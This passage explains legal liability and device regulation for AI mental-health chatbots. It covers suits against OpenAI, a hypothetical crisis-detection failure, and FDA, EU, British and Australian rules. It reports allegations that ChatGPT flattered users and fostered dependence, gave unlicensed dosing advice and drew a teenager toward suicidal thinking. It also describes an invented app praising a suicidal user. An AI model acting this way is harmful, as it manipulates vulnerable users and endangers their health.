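The plaintiffs who asked for coordination allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to foster psychological dependence. They point to its memory for intimate details, human-like expressions of empathy, flattery, constant availability and tendency to prolong conversations. They also allege that OpenAI tested ChatGPT too little and failed to warn users. Blaming these features rather than particular sentences fits the distinction Conway made in Florida. In one of the suits, Zane Shamblin's parents allege that ChatGPT caused their 23-year-old son's mental illness and suicide after an upgrade to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025).

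OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the deaths and has accused one user of misusing it by inducing it to discuss suicide. In a separate suit over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Another case concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss that suit or pause it while related state cases proceed. The judge was deciding whether the federal and state cases overlapped too much, so the ruling does not indicate who will win.

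*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes five more private suits that followed on October 13 and 14, alongside the eight state suits. One is a proposed class action over children's data. Another concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide. His lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) allege that ChatGPT drew him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. They say he had no history of mental illness and that police found no family or emotional cause. If they can prove this, OpenAI will find it harder to blame an earlier illness, as it does in the Raine case. But the absence of another known cause would not prove that ChatGPT caused his death.

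Several plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of giving medical advice without a license. David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington state, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, told him what doses to take and reassured him when he decided to ignore his doctor. He says he was hospitalized with mental-health problems soon after he began consulting it, and claims that OpenAI violated California law (CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*). In another California suit, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

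Cases about a chatbot's medication advice may be easier to prove than cases about its conversation in general. A pharmacologist can testify about what a given dose does to the body, and a chat log records what the chatbot recommended. The plaintiff still has to show that they followed the advice and would have acted differently without it.

### What carries over to apps sold for mental health

Nearly all of these suits concern general-purpose or companion chatbots. A user of an AI mental-health app would have some advantages over those plaintiffs, mostly because of what the company had promised.

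Foreseeability is easier to show when a company advertises help during panic attacks, because it can hardly say that it did not expect distressed users. OpenAI's misuse defense would also be weak for such an app, since talking about dark thoughts is close to its intended purpose. Reliance is easier to show too. Someone who searched for "AI therapist," read that the app was "proven effective" and paid for a year has a record of what the company promised. Garcia, by contrast, had not alleged that her son relied on the therapist character's supposed license.

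A company's promises can also create legal duties. Under a long-standing rule of negligence law, someone who undertakes to protect another person may have to do so with reasonable care, even if they had no duty to start. A company that advertises that its app "recognizes when you're in crisis" has arguably undertaken to do that, and users may have stopped looking for other help as a result. If the company calls the app "clinical-grade", a jury may also consider what a clinic would have done. Neither claim automatically makes the company a clinician under the law, but both weaken the defense that it only sells software.

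Causation, however, may be harder to prove against a mental-health app company than against OpenAI. According to KFF Health News, most plaintiffs suing OpenAI allege that the users first turned to the chatbot for other things, such as schoolwork, and only later confided in it. People usually download a mental-health app because they already feel bad, so the company can more easily argue that the illness would have followed the same course without it.

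A disclaimer may help the company by serving as a warning and by making a user's belief that the app provided therapy look unreasonable. But a user who reads "not a substitute for professional care" does not learn that the crisis detector misses some suicidal messages. Under Florida law as applied in Conway, a failure-to-warn claim fails if the plaintiff did not read the warning label. A company could therefore argue that a user who never opened its privacy policy would have ignored a better warning as well. The user could reply that a warning in a privacy policy is inadequate because hardly anyone reads such policies.

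Terms of service often limit damages, for instance to the price of the subscription. Courts are often unwilling to enforce these limits when a user suffers serious physical injury, especially if the company was grossly negligent. The limits matter more to a user who has lost only money. Someone who paid $690 for an app that did nothing would probably do better with a refund claim under consumer law than with an injury suit. A user who put off effective treatment because of the app could claim more, but would have to show that earlier treatment would probably have helped.

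### One failure and four possible defendants

Suppose an employer pays for the app in the earlier invented example, whose store listing promises that it "recognizes when you're in crisis." After the supplier updates the rented model, the app congratulates an adult user on giving away their possessions instead of asking about suicide. The user attempts suicide that night, survives with permanent injuries, and sues.

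**The app company** is the most obvious defendant. It made the promise, chose to receive the supplier's latest version automatically, and did not repeat its crisis tests. Repeating them would have been a small burden compared with the harm at stake, which is strong evidence of negligence. The company can say that nobody told it about the update, but founders of such apps have publicly worried about their suppliers' safety flaws, and a lawyer could use those statements to show that the risk was foreseeable.

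The hardest thing for the user to prove is what the old reply would have achieved. Someone asked about suicide might answer honestly and call a helpline, or might close the app. The user would need expert testimony, and logs from both companies to show which version produced the reply.

**The model supplier** has more money than the app company but a better defense. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied a rule to Google under which a component's maker is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm. The maker can also be liable if it "substantially participates" in building the component into a product and the combination is defective. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to Character.AI and provided computing services tailored to its needs. A supplier that sells the same model to thousands of businesses is less involved in any one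 app. It could also argue that a model with fewer false alarms is not defective for most purposes, and that the app company was responsible for testing it for crises. Its position would be much worse if it had advertised the model for mental-health use or had known that the update weakened crisis replies.

The contract between the two companies may require the app company to repay the supplier for any damages. That clause determines which company ultimately pays, but it does not bind the user, who never agreed to it.

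**The app store** is probably the hardest party to hold liable. Apple or Google would say that it distributed the app but did not design it. It could also cite Section 230, a 1996 federal law that generally protects online services from liability for content that others supply. That protection is much less certain for an app company whose own software wrote the reply. A store might be more exposed if the injured user were a child and the store had displayed an age rating of 4+.

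**An employer** that provides an app it did not build is not usually liable to an employee just for buying a poor product. The employee's case is stronger if the employer told staff that the app offered crisis support, or received risk alerts and ignored them. In some circumstances, workers' compensation law could prevent the employee from suing. An employer that repeated a false promise from the vendor could try to recover its losses from the vendor if their contract allows it.

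Before a case reaches a jury, the app company may invoke an arbitration clause in its terms of service, which sends the dispute to a private arbitrator and usually rules out class actions. Courts generally enforce these clauses if the user had fair notice and agreed. The outcome of arbitration is often confidential, so other users may never learn of the failure. Minors can usually back out of contracts, as Garcia sought to do on her son's behalf. Depending on the state, relatives who never accepted the terms may also be able to bring their own claims in court over a user's death.

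Suppose the case does reach a jury, which sets the damages at $4 million and assigns 80 percent of the fault to the app company and 20 percent to the supplier. The app company owes $3.2 million but has only $1 million of insurance and no other assets. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the user collects $1 million from the insurer and $800,000 from the supplier. In a state where the user can collect the whole amount from any defendant, the supplier has to cover the remaining $3 million.

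A vendor's insurance might not pay when a chatbot's bad therapeutic advice harms a user. General business policies often exclude professional services, and policies for technology errors often exclude bodily injury. An employer or clinic that buys an app could ask to see the vendor's policy, but a consumer normally has no way to check it.

### Whether FDA authorization would protect a company

The legal protection Michael Abrams of Public Citizen warned the FDA's advisers about would come mainly from preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress has barred states from setting requirements for medical devices that differ from or add to the FDA's. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that this blocks many injury claims over devices with premarket approval. A jury that found such a device's design defective would in effect require a different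 design from the one the FDA approved.

A reasonable argument for this protection is that the FDA considers everyone who might use a device, including those it helps, while a jury sees one person it may have harmed. But premarket trials can easily miss rare failures, and a user injured by such a failure would have no remedy.

For chatbots, the protection would probably be weaker than Abrams feared. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let injury claims proceed over a device that had gone through 510(k) review, which compares a product with an earlier one. The law is less settled for De Novo review, the more likely route for a generative chatbot, because the FDA assesses safety in that process. Even if a chatbot has premarket approval, users can bring some claims that the company broke FDA rules, for example by switching models without the required permission.

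A company whose app is authorized by the FDA could also use the agency's review as evidence that it had been careful, though a jury could disagree. The maker of a wellness app avoids the expense of FDA review, but it has no authorization to cite if a user sues.

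## Rules in the European Union, Britain and Australia

Suppose a company sells a generative chatbot in app stores worldwide as "AI support for anxiety." The chatbot uses CBT techniques, runs on a rented model and does not claim to diagnose. In the United States, the FDA would judge its intended use largely from the company's wording, and the company could probably stay outside device law by replacing "anxiety" with "stress." The European Union, Britain and Australia define medical devices in similar terms, but they would treat this app differently. It would probably need outside assessment in the EU but only the company's own declaration in Great Britain. In Australia, the company might hope to avoid device regulation by displaying a clinical guideline in the app.

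### Device law in the European Union

Under EU law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a purpose such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, treating or alleviating disease. The software must also do more with data than store it, send it or run a simple search. A chatbot does more than that, so its status depends on whether the "anxiety" its maker advertises help with means a disorder or ordinary nervousness. A company that advertises help during panic attacks would struggle to argue that it means ordinary nervousness. One that advertises help with "everyday worries" has a better case, so softer wording can keep an app outside device law in the EU too.

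If the app is a device, it falls into one of four risk classes: I (lowest), IIa, IIb or III. A company can certify an ordinary Class I device itself, but for the higher classes it needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organization that a national authority has approved to assess device makers. The notified body examines the company's quality controls and technical documents, including its clinical evidence.

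Rule 11 of the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation sets the class of most software:

1. Software is in Class IIa if it provides information that people use to make decisions about diagnosis or therapy.
2. It moves up to Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health.
3. It moves up to Class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration.
4. Most other software is in Class I, apart from some that monitors the body.

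Britain's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), also explains the EU rules because they apply in Northern Ireland. According to the MHRA's *Digital Mental Health Technology*, the wording about therapeutic decisions is so broad that almost every mental-health software device will be at least Class IIa. If the anxiety app's chatbot suggests an exercise and the user decides whether to try it, the maker would have a weak argument that the chatbot delivers therapy without informing decisions about it.

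It is harder to say whether the app belongs in a higher class. A bad reply to a suicidal user could contribute to a death, but the app is sold to support decisions mostly about breathing exercises and worried thoughts. The FDA's proposed risk grid raises the same difficulty.

Some older apps can avoid the notified body for now. A company that properly certified its software as Class I under the previous rules by May 2021 may be able to keep selling it until the end of 2028. One condition is that the company does not significantly change the software's design or purpose. Replacing scripted replies with a language model would very probably break that condition.

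The rules also apply to companies outside Europe that offer their apps there. These companies account for much of the market, since Madrid Cagigal and colleagues found the same commercial English-language apps, including Headspace and Wysa, near the top of search results across the seven countries they studied.

### What the AI Act adds

Parts of the EU's AI Act already apply to these apps, whether or not they are medical devices. Since August 2, 2026, companies have had to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI that manipulates people, or exploits weaknesses such as age or disability, in ways likely to cause significant harm. A companion chatbot that pressured a lonely teenager to keep chatting could fall under this ban, but a regulator would have to show that significant harm was likely.

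Suppliers of general-purpose models also have duties, which began in August 2025 for new models. They must document each model's capabilities and limits for companies that build on it, and keep that documentation up to date. This could help the anxiety app's maker, who otherwise depends on whatever the supplier chooses to disclose.

The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" AI. An AI medical device is high-risk if it needs a notified body's assessment, so a Class IIa rating would bring the anxiety app under both sets of rules. The company would have to manage risks throughout the product's life, check the quality of its data, keep logs, and allow for human oversight. These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act set a start date of August 2027, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone it to August 2028.

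The European Commission has also proposed changes to device law that could put some software in lower risk classes. In a lower class, the anxiety app might not need assessment by a notified body or have to meet the high-risk duties.

### Britain looks at both purpose and function

The MHRA published guidance on digital mental-health technology in February 2025. Under this guidance, whether a product counts as a device depends on whether it has a medical purpose and how much its software does.

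A product has a medical purpose if it performs a clinical task for people whose symptoms are, or could be, severe enough for a diagnosis. The MHRA's examples of clinical tasks include "supports" and "reduces" as well as "treats" and "AI therapist," so advertising "support" instead of "therapy" does little to keep a product from having a medical purpose. Leaving out the name of a disorder may not help either, because an app for "worrying" has a medical purpose if its maker implies that people with an anxiety disorder could use it.

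The MHRA looks for such implications in advertising, on social media and in the way people use the product. In one of its examples, a company's website promises only better well-being, but its social media posts suggest that the app lowers the risk of depression. The company can then either treat the app as a medical device or remove the suggestion and make sure that nobody uses the app for a medical purpose and that health-care professionals do not recommend it. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough.

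Another sign of a medical purpose is that an app gives users a standard depression or anxiety questionnaire and lets them continue whatever they score. An app that turned away high scorers would have a better claim to be a wellness product. Turning them away is sensible if the app directs them to proper care, but a company could also avoid this sign of a medical purpose by removing the questionnaire, and would then know less about how ill its users are.

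The MHRA does not treat software as a medical device if it only stores information, passes it on, shows fixed content or makes a calculation users can easily check. A course of ten fixed CBT lessons for anxiety is therefore not a device, despite its medical purpose. An "AI coach / companion / therapist" has enough function to be a device. So does software that gives interactive or personalized output without AI, which would probably include a scripted chatbot like Woebot.

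The anxiety app is therefore very probably a medical device in Britain. Slingshot's Ash would also have difficulty avoiding that classification, despite its notices that it cannot diagnose, because it generates its replies and the company's own study reported changes in users' depression.

### Who assesses the app in Britain

Great Britain (England, Scotland and Wales) still classifies software under rules based on older EU law. Software that allows "direct diagnosis" is in Class IIa and needs assessment by an approved body, the British equivalent of a notified body. A chatbot that only offers CBT exercises would usually fall into Class I, so the company could certify it itself and register it with the MHRA. This is a weakness in the British system, because an app can meet the MHRA's careful test for being a device without anyone independent checking whether it works.

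The MHRA says that even an indicative diagnosis may count as direct diagnosis when the users are laypeople. If the chatbot regularly tells people that they seem to have panic disorder, the company would find it hard to defend classifying the chatbot as Class I.

The app may still need an outside assessor if it is available in Northern Ireland, which applies current EU device law. Under that law, the app is probably in Class IIa. Many app stores have a single category for the United Kingdom, so the MHRA tells companies that use them to comply with both sets of rules. Great Britain currently accepts EU certificates, so one certificate from an EU notified body could cover the whole United Kingdom. A company that reads only Great Britain's classification rules might not realize that it needs a certificate.

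Limbic, the company with the CBT voice agent in the FDA's pilot, obtained British Class IIa certification for another product, Limbic Access, by early 2023. Limbic Access is a chatbot that asks people about their symptoms when they refer themselves to talking therapy in the National Health Service (NHS), and it helps clinicians identify the likely problem. This use fits the MHRA's description of a Class IIa product, in which software estimates the probability of mental-health conditions and clinicians rely on the result. The certificate is evidence that an outside body assessed Limbic Access for this job. It does not cover the company's other products, and it is not evidence that a Limbic chatbot can treat anxiety.

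The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assesses whether treatments and technologies are effective and worth their cost to the NHS. Companies can sell an app to the public without NICE's approval, for example by subscription through Apple's store, so NICE has most influence over companies that want to sell to the NHS.

British regulators are still working out what evidence to ask for. On November 23, 2026, the MHRA and NICE opened a program in which developers and regulators will test ways to evaluate AI mental-health products. *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026), which announced the program, cites research suggesting that 37 percent of adults have used an AI chatbot to support their mental health or well-being, and says that some of these chatbots may be medical devices and others may not. The MHRA's *Digital Mental Health Technology* program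 has also sponsored a standard for clinical studies. The standard is due in early 2027 and will include advice on comparison groups, safety measures and follow-up.

### Australia's exception for apps that cite a guideline

Australia's device regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), also looks first at the maker's intended purpose. A tool is likely to be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose a mental-health condition, monitor symptoms or provide a treatment such as CBT. The company must normally enter such a device in the Australian Register of Therapeutic Goods before selling it.

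Since 2021, however, Australia has excluded some of these devices from regulation. The exclusion covers a digital mental-health tool "based on established clinical practice guidelines" if the software cites and displays them so that users can review them (Federal Register of Legislation, 2021). Tracey Duffy, a senior TGA official, gave the example of a CBT app for severe anxiety that refers to the guidelines of the Australian and New Zealand college of psychiatrists. The Medical Republic's *Digital mental health tools in TGA crosshairs* reports that such an app would be unregulated. A company could therefore make a much stronger claim than "AI support for anxiety" and still avoid device regulation.

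The exclusion gives developers a reason to disclose the treatment their chatbot uses, which helps clinicians who want to check it. But displaying a guideline does not show that the chatbot follows it. A language model can depart from CBT in any reply, and most users could not tell.

The anxiety app therefore probably does not qualify for the exclusion. Every function has to meet the conditions, and an open-ended chatbot can easily go beyond any guideline the company displays. The TGA's *Digital mental health software based medical devices* also rules out the exclusion for new treatments that are still in trials, because clinicians do not yet widely accept them. A company could argue that CBT is well established even if its chatbot is new, but the regulator could reply that an automated therapist is itself a new treatment.

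The company first decides for itself whether the exclusion applies. If it concludes that it does, it can start selling without contacting the TGA. In a July presentation, *Software and AI compliance and reforms*, Harradine (2026) reported that the TGA had found only a few tools that met all the conditions, while people in the sector still believed that the exclusion covered every digital mental-health tool. Many companies may therefore be deciding wrongly, and some may be selling unregistered devices without knowing it.

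An app sold for stress might use another exclusion, for software that improves general wellness through coaching or behavior change. The software must not make decisions about treating any disease. The TGA's *Excluded software* (2024) requires companies to consider everything they publish about the product, "even if it is just a comment on the screen." If a wellness chatbot told a user that it could treat their panic disorder, the company might struggle to argue that this comment should not count when deciding whether the app is excluded.

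The government created the mental-health exclusion partly to avoid duplicating national standards for digital mental-health care. But those standards are a poor substitute for device regulation, because they are usually voluntary and apply to the organizations that provide services, not to individual products. An app that is not part of a clinical service could fall outside both the standards and device regulation.

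In a public consultation, 62 percent of respondents opposed keeping the exclusion. The TGA's *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Medical Device Software including Artificial Intelligence* (2025) then concluded that the exclusion was "no longer appropriate" and needed urgent review. A year later, the agency was still developing options to change or remove it. In the TGA's *Digital Mental Health Tools User Survey* (2026), 78 percent of consumers thought someone should check or approve these tools before release, and 16 professionals (22 percent) reported having seen or experienced an adverse event. The sample was small and self-selected (42 consumers and 79 professionals), so the survey is better evidence that problems occur than of how common they are.

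Australia is also considering rules that would apply whether or not a chatbot has a medical purpose. The lower house of parliament has passed amendments that would require online services to protect children from chatbots designed to simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*. The amendments would not ban children from using chatbots.

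### The four systems compared

The table shows the probable result for the anxiety app. The entries for Great Britain leave out Northern Ireland, where EU device law applies.

| System | Does the claim or the function decide? | Who checks before sale? | Who hears of changes afterward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Mostly the claim, though design and distribution also count | The FDA if the app is a device that needs review, nobody if it is a wellness product | The FDA for important changes to a reviewed device, nobody for a wellness product |
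| European Union | Mostly the claim, with a low minimum for function | A notified body if the app is in Class IIa or above | The notified body, for substantial changes |
| Great Britain | Both, including how people really use the app | The company itself in Class I, an approved body if the app diagnoses | In Class I, mainly the company, which must assess each change itself |
| Australia | The claim, then whether the app meets an exclusion | Nobody if an exclusion applies, otherwise the TGA or another assessor, depending on the class | The TGA or certifying body for significant changes, nobody if an exclusion applies |

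The last column matters most for an app that uses another company's model. If a supplier's update makes the app worse in a crisis, a regulator learns of it only if the app's company notices, decides that the change is significant and reports it. The TGA acknowledges that its system has not yet been tested against devices that change constantly, and that significant changes may be hard to identify. EU and British regulators face the same problem. A certificate records that an assessor accepted one version, and the company still has to test later ones.

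Incident reports can reveal some of the changes that companies miss. Anyone can report problems with medicines and devices on the MHRA's Yellow Card website, and the MHRA has made it clearer there that this includes digital mental-health products. It has also added incidents involving AI therapy chatbots to its examples of what manufacturers may have to report. By contrast, Golden and Aboujaoude found that none of the seven evaluation frameworks they compared specified systematic monitoring for harm after launch. But users can report a bad reply only if they recognize it, and someone the chatbot has wrongly reassured may see nothing to report.

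### Enforcement so far

Italy's data-protection authority imposed the clearest European penalty in 2025, when it fined Luka, the US company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. In February 2023, the authority had ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data. It found that the company had not identified a valid legal basis for using the data at that time, that its privacy notice was inadequate, and that it did not check users' ages although it said minors could not use the service. The age checks Luka added later also had flaws. Under Italian law, Luka could challenge the fine in court or settle by paying half.

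The authority only had to compare the company's documents and sign-up process with the law. It did not have to show that Replika was a medical device or had harmed anyone's mental health. Even so, more than two years passed between the order and the fine. The penalty did not establish whether Replika's conversations were safe.

Enforcement under device law is less evident. The MHRA's program has produced guidance, training, research and a clearer route for complaints, but its list of results includes no action against a chatbot company. Guidance may have persuaded some companies to change their claims or seek certification without a public case. It would probably have less effect on a small developer abroad that has never heard of the MHRA.

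Australia has announced more active plans. The TGA has made software devices one of its 12 enforcement priorities for 2026 and 2027, according to Clayton Utz's *Healthcare software*. Its powers range from warning letters to civil penalties and criminal prosecution. In July 2026 Harradine said a review of health chatbots was still at the planning stage. The agency intends to identify the suppliers and make them either remove medical functions or register their products before continuing to sell them. A chatbot's maker could add a filter to block diagnoses, but the agency would then need to test whether the filter worked.

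Experience with existing software suggests that the agency will have to look for problems itself. Companies are supposed to seek approval again after making extensive changes. In November 2024, Duffy said that some had reported their changes, others had come to the agency's attention through outside complaints, and others had ignored the requirement.
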